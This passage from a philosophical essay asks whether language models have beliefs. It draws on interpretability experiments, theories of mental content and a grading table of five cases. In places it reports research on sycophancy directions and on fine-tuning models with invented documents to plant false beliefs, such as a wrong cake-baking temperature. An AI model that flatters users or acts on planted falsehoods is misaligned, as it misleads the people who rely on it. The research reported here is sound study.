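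*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports interventions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on 1,024 factual questions. The researchers separated a general truth direction, shared by several kinds of statement, from directions specific to one kind, then pushed the activity in layer 15 away from truth (α = −2). Both kinds of direction affected the answers, but the specific ones had much more influence. The direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did more damage than the general one. The effect was larger on questions where the model had been more confident. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour seems to require specific ones.

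*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports other experiments, using questions about things that don't exist, which a model should decline to answer but often answers with invented facts. A direction found by subtracting averages separated real things from fake ones perfectly. But when the researchers used it to intervene, the model refused less often and made up more, the opposite of what they intended. They think the direction had captured differences in how the questions were constructed.

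A direction the researchers chose by hand worked better. It reduced fabrication on 100 questions about fake things from about 70% to about 40%, without causing the model to refuse any of 50 questions about real ones. But amplifying a single learned feature by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused, and switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished real from fake had no effect on its behaviour. So a model can contain a perfect signal that something is fictitious and still write as if it were real. On an interventionist view, that signal doesn't explain the model's answers.

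How well a direction carries over to new statements also depends on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they marked nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. The early layers may represent whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together without yet taking "not" into account. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. A failure in one layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a more general representation of truth in later layers.

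The effect of an intervention can reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that made a model more inclined to answer "yes" to factual questions when the prompt was short. When the researchers tested the same intervention on questions about chakras, it had opposite effects with an empty prompt and at the end of a long conversation on the subject. A causal claim that holds at the start of a conversation may therefore be false of the same model later on, so researchers need to test the model in the context where they want to explain its behaviour.

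These results are evidence against the idea that language models have one all-purpose marker for truth that controls what they write, but they are much weaker evidence against particular beliefs. Sydney's assistant could have a state that represents her fridge as empty, and use it, without having any general way of marking statements as true. Kenneth Li and colleagues set a good precedent for testing such a state, using a model they trained on moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, changed the colour of a piece in that representation, and saw the model's predictions shift to moves that were legal on the altered board. To test the assistant, researchers would change the state that represents the fridge as empty and check whether the shopping list, the dinner plan and the answer to "what's in my fridge?" all changed to match.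 Changes in all three would be better evidence of a belief than a change in one answer, because a belief is supposed to affect many different things.

### Whether a flexible enough search finds anything it looks for

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued around 1990 that if a system runs a program whenever its states can be paired with the program's states, then almost everything runs every program. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern in them would match the word processor WordStar. A similar problem arises if finding a belief in a network only requires some way to match the network's activity to the belief.

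The usual response is to require that interventions match as well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this requirement into a theory of when a physical system carries out a computation. In one of the paper's examples, a network receives two pairs of shapes and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. It might check the first pair for a match, then the second, and compare the results.

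To test this, researchers show the network two diamonds followed by a square and a circle. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is "no". They then replace the activity that supposedly records the second comparison with the activity from a trial in which the second pair did match. If the network works in three steps, it should now answer "yes", although the shapes it was shown haven't changed. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

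In a trained network, a step of the algorithm usually doesn't correspond to a particular group of neurons. Researchers first have to translate the network's activity into new coordinates, and the choice of translation raises the worry about triviality again. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs can be counted, that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that each layer could produce any of the outputs, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, if every input produces different activity, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from that activity, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and find activity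 that leads to the required answer. The translation then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana", and an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. With flexible translations, the algorithm matched language models perfectly on held-out test cases, even when the models had random weights and had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that could not do the task. Such a match therefore can't show that the algorithm explains a model's success, because the algorithm fits equally well when the model fails.

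One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotating the coordinates. When Sutter and colleagues did this, they got a close match only for the fully trained model. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet found a large language model that stored such a step in a form simple translations would miss, but small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so. Sutter and colleagues also object that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Lewis faced a similar difficulty with properties, and needed naturalness to distinguish electric charge from arbitrary groupings such as the Tuesday donkeys.

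Geiger and colleagues recommend judging these explanations by how well they generalise and predict. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Since their flexible translations did work on new sentences of the same kind, a serious test would need a different kind of sentence or task. It should also include a network with random weights. If the method finds a belief there too, the finding probably comes from the method rather than the network.

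This worry hardly affects the truth-direction experiments, because adding a multiple of one direction is about as simple as an intervention can be. But such a simple method could miss a belief that the model stores in a more complicated way.

### Whether a lower-level explanation replaces the belief

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street use the term "etiological strategy" for the common argument that a description of how language models work is enough to show that they have no beliefs. The argument offers a different account of where the behaviour comes from. On this account, an assistant puts beer on the list because it multiplied some matrices, or because its training rewarded it for predicting the next word, not because it believes that the fridge is empty. Grzankowski and his colleagues conclude that the strategy seriously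 challenges generous claims about AI minds but doesn't rule out attributing undemanding states such as beliefs.

The version about matrices is Kim's exclusion argument applied to a computer, and the same reply works. The arithmetic is enough to produce the list, as Sydney's neurons are enough to move her legs. If that showed the assistant had no belief, it would show Sydney had none either. To find out what made the difference, we have to ask whether the model would have written much the same list if the arithmetic had been different but the model had still represented the fridge as empty. If so, the belief explains something that the exact arithmetic doesn't.

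The version about training confuses what a system was selected to do with how it does it. Shanahan's remark that a bare model only predicts sequences of words is an example. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about many things, partly because this helped them reproduce. A model might likewise represent what is true because this helps it predict text. To find out whether it does, we have to study the trained network, because a description of its training isn't enough.

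Some explanations based on a system's history, however, replace the belief. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to slight movements people made as he reached the right number. This explanation replaced the claim that Hans could add because only it predicted when he would fail.

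The same standard applies to Sydney's assistant. Perhaps it wrote "beer" only because shopping lists in its training data often include beer. If so, it should be just as likely to write "beer" when she says the fridge is already full of it. If it instead leaves beer off the list and stops suggesting a trip to the shop, its training data alone can't explain the difference between the two conversations. The explanation has to include something in the instance that changed with what she said about the fridge.

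## Testing whether what the belief is about can be traced to physical facts

Suppose researchers find a state in Sydney's assistant that changes with what she says about her fridge and controls what goes on the shopping list. This would help explain the list, but not what makes the state about her fridge, rather than about her message or nothing at all. Posłajko's third criterion requires an intelligible explanation of how a belief gets its content from more basic facts, but not a definition of belief in physical terms.

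A belief's content, or what it is about, is hard to explain in physical terms because it is so unlike ordinary physical relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out an argument usually credited to Franz Brentano or Roderick Chisholm. If the sun shines on a garden, both the sun and the garden must exist, but a child can love Santa and hope to meet a unicorn even though neither exists. Beliefs can also be false, whereas a stone can't fall incorrectly. The philosopher Nicholas Shea says the task is to find "illuminating explanatory connections" between content and properties that are not semantic, mental or normative. So it doesn't help to say that Sydney's belief is about beer because she means beer by it, because meaning something already involves content.

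### What a frog's brain state is about

Philosophers often test theories of content with the example of a frog that snaps at passing flies but also at small pellets flicked past it. If R is the brain state that triggers the snap, a theory of content should specify what R is about and whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

On the simplest causal theory, R is about whatever causes it. Since flies and pellets both cause R, it is about flies-or-pellets, and the frog was right about the pellet. The theory makes error impossible, because anything that causes R is part of what R is about. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The problem affects memory as well as perception. If hearing about a friend's childhood dog reminds Scott of his cat, then on this theory his thoughts about his cat are partly about talk of dogs.

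Fred Dretske tried to account for error by appealing to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it is too damaged to pump, and most philosophers who take this approach think it has that function because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Similarly, R could have the function of carrying information about flies even if it sometimes fails to do so. On Dretske's strict definition of information, one thing indicates another only if, in normal background conditions, the probability of the second given the first is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, but not once squirrels start ringing them too.

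Suppose that one in every hundred things that triggered R in the ancestral pond was a drifting seed. The probability of a fly given R was then 0.99, so under this definition R never indicated flies. R may still have indicated small, dark, moving things with a probability of 1, but a pellet is also a small, dark, moving thing, so the frog was again right about the pellet. If we loosen the definition enough to include flies, both "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" qualify as the content of R.

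Dretske found the same problem in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Nothing in the bacteria's history favours either description.

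He suggested that a creature can represent the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because the distant thing is then all the different signals have in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every creature uses only a limited list of signals, and its state could be about that list. The suggestion also seems to rule out innate perceptual states.

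Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use R instead of those that produce it. R helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing they swallowed fed them, so on her approach R is about food. R is then mistaken when a pellet triggers it, but also when a fly with no nutritional value does. A biologist who studies the frog's eye may still prefer to say that R represents a small moving target.

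Other philosophers derive content from a state's role in reasoning. We can learn little about content this way in a frog, because R would respond to a dark spot and trigger a snap even if the pond had always been full of pellets. Sydney's beliefs have much richer roles. Her belief that Paris is the capital of France connects with her beliefs about embassies, trains and the Eiffel Tower. But connections among beliefs alone don't determine what the beliefs are about, just as an unlabelled railway diagram could fit any network with the same layout. If we add connections to perception and action, the disjunction problem returns.

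Brian Loar held that a thought's role determines its real content, which the sentences we use to attribute beliefs may fail to capture. Amir Horowitz objects in Studia Semiotyczne that if our whole practice of attributing content could be wrong, we would have no reason to call the property that role determines "content".

| Account | What makes R about something | What R is about | Is the pellet a mistake? |
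|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causation | What causes it | Flies or pellets | No |
| Function of indicating (Dretske) | What it evolved to carry information about | Flies, or small dark moving things | Depends on the description |
| Use (Millikan) | What its users needed in order to do their job | Food | Yes |
| Role in reasoning | Its connections with other states | Hardly anything definite | No clear answer |

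According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory suffers from indeterminacy if it supports several contents where science and common sense support only one. People may disagree about whether a neuron that responds to prey represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but they are reluctant to say that it represents all four. Bergman (2024) thinks that theories based on function can accept some indeterminacy, but that their defenders have to work out how much and what kind.

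By Posłajko's relaxed standard, these theories are partly successful. They show how a piece of tissue could have the job of responding to food and could fail at it. But the contents they provide are coarse. Sydney can believe that the bottle at the back of the fridge is beer without believing that her birthday present is beer, even if the bottle is her present. These theories are far from explaining how her beliefs can differ in this way, since they can't settle whether a content is "fly" or "small dark thing".

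### Rosenberg's case that evolution cannot fix content

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher of biology at Duke University, concludes that nothing has content. He agrees with Millikan and Dretske that natural selection (counting learning by trial and error as a form of it) is the only physical process that produces creatures whose behaviour suits their circumstances. He infers that if brain states have content, it must come from selection. Much of *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism* (Rosenberg, 2012) argues that selection can't supply it.

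The argument comes from Fodor, who wrote that "Darwin cares how many flies you eat" but not how you describe them. In a pond without pellets, a frog that detects flies and one that detects flies-or-pellets catch the same number of flies. Fodor later used this argument against Darwin's theory. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and if the two always go together, he thought, the theory gave no basis for saying that selection favoured the pumping rather than the noise.

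Rosenberg answers that selection only removes what does badly and never favours anything. If a helpful gene sits next to a slightly harmful one, the two will spread together, and selection can remove the harmful one only after a chromosome happens to break between them. He thinks biologists can accept this, but philosophers who wanted selection to pick out a single content can't.

Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, applies the argument to people. Someone sees a currawong, an Australian bird that looks like a crow. Her belief might be the false one that it is a crow, or the true one that it is a crow or a currawong. Rosenberg holds that if she has no other contact with currawongs, nothing in her evolution or learning determines which belief she has. No fact settles whether she believes it is "a crow or a currawong", even though that content is precise,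 so the problem is different from vagueness.

More recently, in *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) has used neuroscience research on rats to argue that content isn't needed to explain behaviour. On this view, the belief that Paris is the capital of France affects behaviour differently from the belief that 2 is the only even prime, but not because their contents differ. Cells in and around a rat's hippocampus fire in patterns that depend on the rat's location, direction and speed. By recording which cells fire, in what order and how strongly, researchers can tell where a rat is and predict which path it will choose. Since human brains contain the same kinds of cells in a similar arrangement, Rosenberg infers that they work in the same way.

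The argument from selection proves less than Rosenberg concludes. Even if selection only removes things, the surviving frogs were spared because they got more food, and pellets gave them none. This is a reason to leave pellets out of R's content, though it doesn't decide between "fly" and "food". The bird-watcher's present dispositions also matter. If a friend tells her that the bird is a currawong and she says "Oh, I was wrong", that is some evidence that she believed it was a crow. Her history and her reasoning together narrow the possibilities further than either does alone. Rosenberg could reply that her words need interpreting as well. Nobody has shown that the narrowing ever leaves exactly one proposition.

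The rats are weaker evidence still. Researchers can predict a rat's path because its cells' firing is correlated with places, and Dretske hoped to build content from this kind of relation. Rosenberg is right that a correlation can't be true or false. But if the cells fired as though the rat were at the left end of a maze when it was at the right end, and the rat turned the wrong way as a result, many people would say that it had made a mistake, and Rosenberg hasn't shown that they would be wrong. It is also a large step from a rat's position in a maze to a person's belief about a capital city.

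### Structure without content

Horowitz's conclusion is almost as radical as Rosenberg's, but he keeps more of folk psychology. He thinks inner states have a logical structure but no content. In *Posłajko on Belief Similarities*, he prefers structure to a purely physical description for the reason behind Dennett's stockbroker example. The stockbroker could have placed the same order through many different movements, and a purely physical description would miss what those movements have in common. Contents and logical structures would both capture it, but Horowitz accepts only structures because they assume less.

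Logical structure is not quite enough to determine what a belief is about. Sydney wants a beer and believes that if she opens the fridge she will get one. Her flatmate wants a bath and believes that if he turns on the tap he will get one. Their desires and beliefs have the same form, but she opens a fridge and he turns on a tap. Something has to connect one of her inner symbols with the fridge.

Horowitz (2023), in *Content ascriptions, indeterminacy, and naturalism*, argues that people attribute contents in response to natural facts, including relations between inner states and outside objects, but that these attributions are true only relative to a practice. In an example he takes from Saul Kripke, a man named Schmidt really proved the theorem Kurt Gödel is famous for, and someone knows nothing about Gödel except that he "proved" it. Her word "Gödel" refers to Gödel if our practice is to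 trace the history of a name, but to Schmidt if our practice is to find whoever fits her description. Horowitz holds that the word refers to nobody apart from any practice.

On this view indeterminacy is harmless, because nobody expects a complicated human practice to have an answer for every case. A realist who thinks content exists independently of how we attribute it can't dismiss the frog case so easily. But Horowitz and the realist may accept all the same physical relations, and disagree only about whether content consists in those relations or whether they merely prompt us to attribute it. If Horowitz is right, our practice of attributing beliefs explains why an attribution is correct, much as diplomatic practice explains who counts as a head of state. That explanation links belief attributions to more basic facts in an intelligible way, but it depends on the people who make the attributions,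 and they too seem to have beliefs.

Zawidzki's comparison of belief to money is a good reason not to treat the third criterion as decisive. Money depends on people's preferences, and a preference for beer over wine has content just as a belief about beer does. If content has no physical explanation, then neither does money, yet nobody concludes that economists study something unreal. However, the comparison doesn't help to explain content and only shows how much else depends on the explanation.

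Dennett's appeal to natural selection, which Zawidzki takes up, explains why interpretation works so well, but it doesn't show that only one interpretation is correct.

### Content from conscious experience

Some philosophers, including Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, think that the content of thought derives from conscious experience and that it is a mistake to look for its source elsewhere. On their view, when Sydney sees a red square, her experience presents something red and square to her, and she doesn't need an evolutionary history for that.

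Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment makes the idea attractive. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical double of a living man. The double has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so theories based on selection imply that its states have no content. Yet if it is conscious, it seems to see the trees around it and to wonder how it got there. Davidson himself denied that it would have any thoughts.

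Experience doesn't easily explain what ordinary beliefs are about, though. In dreamless sleep, Sydney still believes there is beer in the fridge. Her experience of a crow might also be identical to her experience of a currawong, so it isn't obvious how experience alone could make her belief one about crows rather than currawongs. A defender can say that a sleeper's beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they would produce, but that brings back dispositions and the questions about interpreting them. There is also no agreed physical explanation of consciousness, so this account would trace content to something more basic without yet tracing it to physical facts. For AI systems, it would make content depend on whether they are conscious, as Schwitzgebel's full notion of belief partly does.

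### What could fix content in a system trained on text

A model trained only on text has had no contact with flies or fridges. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to predict the islanders' messages well enough to take one islander's place in everyday chat. But when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Today's models would give decent advice about the bear, so the story no longer works as a prediction, but it still raises the question of what could connect a model's states with bears.

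The meaning of a model's words is a separate matter from the content of its inner states. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that a parrot's brain may well represent things even if the parrot's "speech" means nothing. He thinks the chatbots of the time produced literally meaningless text, which people treated as meaningful in a kind of make-believe from which they could still learn facts. By his own account, this doesn't count against there being content inside the network, where a representationalist would look for a belief.

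Training is the counterpart of natural selection. It strengthens connections that make the next token more probable, so it gives the network's states a function in roughly Dretske's sense, but that function seems to be to predict text. A state that makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" would have survived training even if Paris were not the capital, as long as people kept writing that it was. In the comparison with Dretske's bacteria, text corresponds to magnetic north and the world corresponds to the mud.

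Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that language models can overcome this difficulty, which they named the vector grounding problem in a 2023 paper (a vector is a list of numbers, like those a network's layers produce). They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", such as having senses and a body, or sharing an understanding with a conversation partner. The one that matters for content is a connection between an inner state and the thing it is about. They argue that this connection requires the state to carry information about the thing and to have acquired the function of carrying it. Text already carries much information about the world, because people mostly write about things that affect them. Fine-tuning on human ratings can then supply the function, because raters reward true answers and training therefore keeps some states because they track the facts.

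Their argument is strongest when the raters check the facts. A rater who relies on memory rewards whatever sounds true to her, so the state that survives training might be about what raters will accept. Much recent training avoids this problem by using automatic checks. If a model is rewarded only when the program it writes runs correctly, a broken program fails even if everyone thinks it works. There is good reason to think that states that survive this training are about the program itself and not just about text that describes programs.

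A model's words might also get their reference from people's use of them. We can refer to Aristotle even if we know little about him, because we got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that a language model's words may refer in this way, since its training text comes from people who belong to such chains. Mallory reports a possible obstacle. The philosopher David Kaplan held that someone joins the chain only by intending to repeat the name as others used it. If so, a model would need intentions before its words could refer in this way, and the content of those intentions would also have to be traced to physical facts.

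Borrowing from human usage can't explain how a name that a language model invents refers to something. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem in 2024 for the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people wrote and add no content of their own. If Sydney's assistant notices an unlabelled jar through her fridge camera and starts to call it "Jar 7", no earlier human use connects the name to the jar. Either the name refers to nothing, which is hard to believe once Sydney has used it to find the jar, or something about the assistant connects the two. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretivists can explain this simply, by crediting the model with beliefs and intentions about the thing it names.

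Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about things in the world. A camera gives the model a grid of pixel values, and a state could be about the pixels just as it could be about the words. Having several independent sources of information about the same thing does help. If one state responds to Sydney's messages, the camera and a weight sensor in the shelf, and the assistant checks each source against the others and corrects it, it is much more natural to say that the state is about the fridge, because the fridge is what the three have in common. This was Dretske's idea about learning. Loewer's objection still applies, since the state could be about the list of three signals, but that description becomes less plausible each time the system learns to use another source.

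In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we should begin with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and work out what follows. On their view, answering a question is evidence of knowledge, and knowing something involves believing it. They treat the lack of grounding as one of many supposed deficiencies, and reply that models either have the missing thing or don't need it. This is a reasonable way to argue that belief attributions to models are true, and it resembles Posłajko's easy argument that Smith has beliefs about Linux. But it can't meet the third criterion, because it assumes that the answers have content without explaining where the content comes from.

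Cappelen and Dever also speculate that models may have "alien" contents, which no human sentence expresses. If so, "the fridge is empty" might be only the nearest English equivalent of what the state represents, just as "fly" may be only the nearest English word for what R represents.

### Whether a model represents Paris or texts about Paris

Suppose researchers find a state that makes a model answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. The state might represent that Paris is the capital, or only that texts describe it as the capital. Both are true during training, so the model's usual answers don't show which one the state represents. To find out, researchers need situations in which the texts and the facts differ.

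Suppose the French government moved to Lyon, and an assistant with web access read the official announcement while millions of older pages still listed Paris as the capital. We could then give the assistant some tasks that depend on where the capital is, such as advising a diplomat where to open an embassy, and others that depend on what texts contain, such as completing a sentence from a 2020 encyclopedia.

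| Test | If the state represents that Paris is the capital | If the state represents only that texts say so |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads a reliable announcement of the move | The state changes at once | The state hardly changes, since most texts still say "Paris" |
| Researchers switch the state from "Paris" to "Lyon" | The advice to the diplomat changes, but the encyclopedia sentence still ends in "Paris" | The encyclopedia sentence changes first, and the advice changes only if the model relies on what texts say |
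| Researchers train the model on thousands of copies of one article that it has reason to distrust | The state hardly changes | The state changes with the number of copies |

Switching the state is a better test than asking the model, because it shows which tasks the state controls. The model will readily explain that stories place Santa at the North Pole and that he doesn't exist, but its training text contains that explanation too, so asking is not enough. The model probably tracks both Paris and what people write about Paris, so researchers would look for two states that they can change separately.

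The evidence is mixed. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if training on text alone had mainly taught them what people write. Later work suggests that models do more than track how often a claim appears. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on definitions that carried one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with one particular tag agreed with the rest of the training material. When the researchers then added new definitions, the models made more use of those with the reliable tag. The model that identified 350°F as the usual advice for cakes but still chose the planted 450°F also distinguished what people commonly say from what it treated as correct.

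Even clear results on all three tests would leave some alternatives open. The state might represent that Paris is the capital, or that the most reliable sources agree that it is. But most people also learned this fact from a book or a teacher, and we don't say they believe only that books state it. Capitals are also a difficult example because a city's status as a capital depends partly on what official documents state. Sydney's fridge is an easier example. If she says it is empty and the camera shows six bottles of beer, the assistant should take beer off the shopping list and still be able to report what she said. If researchers can then change the state that determines what is on the list without changing the report, that state tracks something other than her words.

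## Grading a belief on the three criteria, with worked cases

Sydney's assistant could do well on one criterion and badly on another. Researchers might find a state that controls the whole shopping list, in a model that works unlike any other, and still be unable to explain what makes that state about her fridge. Posłajko allows for such mixed results. He compares his criteria to those for a psychological diagnosis, which depends on several linked but separable signs.

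### Why the results form a profile

Meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting another. Valves control the flow of water but have little else in common. Headaches are alike in many people and lead them to take medicine, but they aren't about anything. An oak's rings record dry summers in a way botanists can explain, but that record doesn't affect what the tree does. The criteria do affect one another, though. If people who share a belief are very different from each other, the belief will probably explain little of what they do.

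A single score would hide all this. If we gave each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points and added them up, a headache might get 2 for similarity, 2 for causation and 0 for content, for a total of 4. A belief that got 1 on each would total 3, so the headache would count as the more real belief. Posłajko rules this out by requiring a real belief both to have content and to help cause behaviour, so points elsewhere can't make up for a zero on either. Among beliefs that meet this requirement, there is no fixed rule for how much similarity makes up for weak causation. A profile should also distinguish failed criteria from untested ones, since the next experiment could change an untested result much more easily.

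Which criterion matters most depends on what the attribution is for. A hospital engineer who wants a robot to stop going to the wrong drawer needs to know about causation, because if a stored location guides the robot, correcting that location will correct what the robot does. Someone who has tested one model and wants to draw conclusions about others needs to know about similarity. Deciding whether a statement was a lie requires knowing what the speaker's belief was about, so that we can compare it with what the speaker said.

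Philosophers also disagree about how much weight each criterion should get. Horowitz notes that Posłajko justifies calling a property both natural and real partly by its role in causal explanations. Horowitz asks why we need to mention naturalness if we can check for that role directly. Zawidzki puts the most weight on whether a category supports surprising predictions, as money does. Both have a point, but neither test alone picks out what is special about beliefs, because headaches also cause behaviour and doctors can make useful generalisations about them.

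### Who has to prove what

Many entries in a profile will be uncertain, so the verdict often depends on what we assume until we have more evidence. Posłajko would assume that beliefs are not real, because he thinks it is more cautious to posit less structure.

The main argument against this default is that people predict one another very well. Horowitz sets it out as follows:

1. Folk psychology is extremely good at predicting behaviour.
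2. Folk psychology postulates beliefs.
3. Whatever an extremely predictive theory postulates is real.

It follows that beliefs are real. Posłajko disputes the first premise. He accepts that people are good at prediction but doubts that this is because they use a theory of beliefs. He relies on Dennett's distinction between folk psychology as a craft, which people practise when they deal with one another, and as an ideology, which is what they say about the craft. People can be good at the craft even if what they say about it is wrong, just as a good cyclist can be wrong about how balance works.

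Horowitz thinks this reply goes wrong by talking about a theory. People attribute beliefs and then predict successfully, so we only have to ask whether the attribution contributed to the success. Zawidzki adds that belief would hardly have become so central to everyday talk if it had no predictive value. He considers another explanation, that people mostly cite beliefs afterwards to make sense of what someone did, as they have often cited supernatural forces. Work by the psychologist Bertram Malle provides some evidence for this, suggesting that people explain actions by reasons more to justify them than to predict them. But Zawidzki doesn't think this explanation can account for long-term planning that depends on keeping track of what other people believe.

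Posłajko tends to understate how much his cautious position assumes. He explains successful prediction by mental processes that work without attributing beliefs, which is itself a substantial claim about how minds work. Those processes must respond to something regular in the person whose behaviour they predict, and he needs to give some account of it. However, successful prediction doesn't show that the regularity is the same in every believer, still less that it has content. Horowitz himself accepts the argument only as evidence for inner states with a logical structure. So everyday success in prediction is a fairly good reason to raise the grade for causation, a weaker reason to raise the grade for similarity, and hardly any reason to raise the grade for content.

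Posłajko can't give the same reply about language models. Smolin and Wilder used equations to predict a model's decisions about a case. The equations had no unconscious social skills, and their only input about the case was the inferred degree of belief, so the attribution contributed to the success. But an equation they had fitted to two subjects also worked on a third. The content of the belief mattered mainly when they chose which questions to group together, which fits Horowitz's view that successful prediction is evidence of structure, not content.

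Grzankowski and colleagues recommend what looks like the opposite default. They would attribute mental states to anything that appears to have them, unless there is a specific reason not to. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen-pal we had never seen. We would conclude that the pen-pal had a mind, so Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to deny that he had one just because he turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues apply this default to beliefs and desires, but urge more caution about consciousness. Someone could consistently follow both their default and Posłajko's, because theirs concerns when to attribute a belief and his concerns how real to consider it afterwards.

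### Five cases

The table grades five cases as low, middling, high or unknown. "Experiment" means the entry rests on a test someone has carried out, and "argument" means it rests on reasoning, including thought experiments. The robot is Schwitzgebel's example of a nurse's assistant that left the pills in the second drawer and doesn't know that someone has moved them.

| Attribution | Similarity between believers | Causal explanation | Physical grounding of content |
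|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat believes that the room is too cold | Low: metal strips and digital sensors share little beyond their job (argument) | High for the inner state: if you warm the sensor, the heating stops (experiment) | Middling: the wiring explains what the state responds to, but a designer chose the wiring (argument) |
| A person believes that Kennedy went to Harvard | Low to middling: the scholar and the student are very different (argument), but people who interpret a story alike have similar brain activity (experiment) | Middling: without the belief they would answer some questions differently, but little else follows from it alone (argument) | Low to middling: the name's history leads back to Kennedy, but no theory yields the exact content (argument) |
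| A strong language model believes that Paris is the capital of France | Middling: different models share many errors and some internal structure (experiment, on other contents) | Middling: changing internal activity changes factual answers, but not always as intended (experiment, on smaller models) | Unknown: the state might represent the city or what texts say about it (argument) |
| A model trained on invented documents believes that cakes bake at 450°F | Unknown: nobody has compared different models that share this belief with models that lack it (argument) | Middling to high: the training changed oven code and safety advice (experiment) | Low: the model met the claim only in invented texts (argument) |
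| A care robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer | Unknown: robots from different makers might store locations very differently (argument) | High, if changing the stored location changes where the robot looks and what it tells the nurses (argument) | Middling to high: the robot put the pills there itself, and its state can be wrong about them (argument) |

The thermostat gets higher grades than the person on two of the three criteria. The grades only measure how real a state is once we have decided that it is a belief, so they don't show that the thermostat is more of a believer than the person. A thermostat doesn't draw conclusions or tell anyone that the room is cold, so by most ordinary standards it has no belief to grade. Its high grade for causation shows only that it has an inner state that turns on the heating.

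The person's row rests almost entirely on argument, partly because researchers can't rerun a person with one belief changed, and partly because the usual example began as a philosopher's illustration.

By ordinary standards, the attribution about Paris is the safest of the three about AI systems, but the experiments in its row tested other beliefs or smaller models. Smolin and Wilder don't fill this gap, because they tested estimates of uncertain matters, not settled facts. Similarity would also be hard to test directly, since almost no capable model lacks the belief and could serve as a comparison. There is some evidence against a high grade for causation, because the direct weight edits that Slocum and colleagues tried often planted only one consequence of a fact. Either the editing method is crude, or the model has no single state that guides everything it does with a fact.

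The row about cakes needs more caution than the published examples suggest. Slocum and colleagues classed the cake claim among their nine most blatant falsehoods, the group in which planting beliefs worked least well. The claim was also part of a package of bad advice that included using frozen butter and adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. They mostly report results for groups of facts, so the evidence about cakes in particular comes largely from sample answers, along with a test of whether longer reasoning weakened planted beliefs. Cakes were one of six topics in that test, and the average across the topics hardly changed.

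Even so, the cake belief has better causal evidence than the Paris belief, because researchers could compare the model with the same model before training. The trained model also applied the false temperature when asked to write software, which its training texts had not taught it to do. This suggests that a single state guides the model's behavior, rather than many separate habits learned in training. To confirm this, researchers would have to find that state and change it.

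The high grades in the robot's row are predictions, because no experiments have tested them. An engineer could easily check them by changing the stored location and seeing whether the robot both searched a different drawer and gave the nurses a different answer. Moving the cabinet across the room would help settle what the state is about. If the robot went to the cabinet's new position, its state would be about the drawer, but if it went to the old spot, the state might be about a position on the floor.

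### Common mistakes in grading

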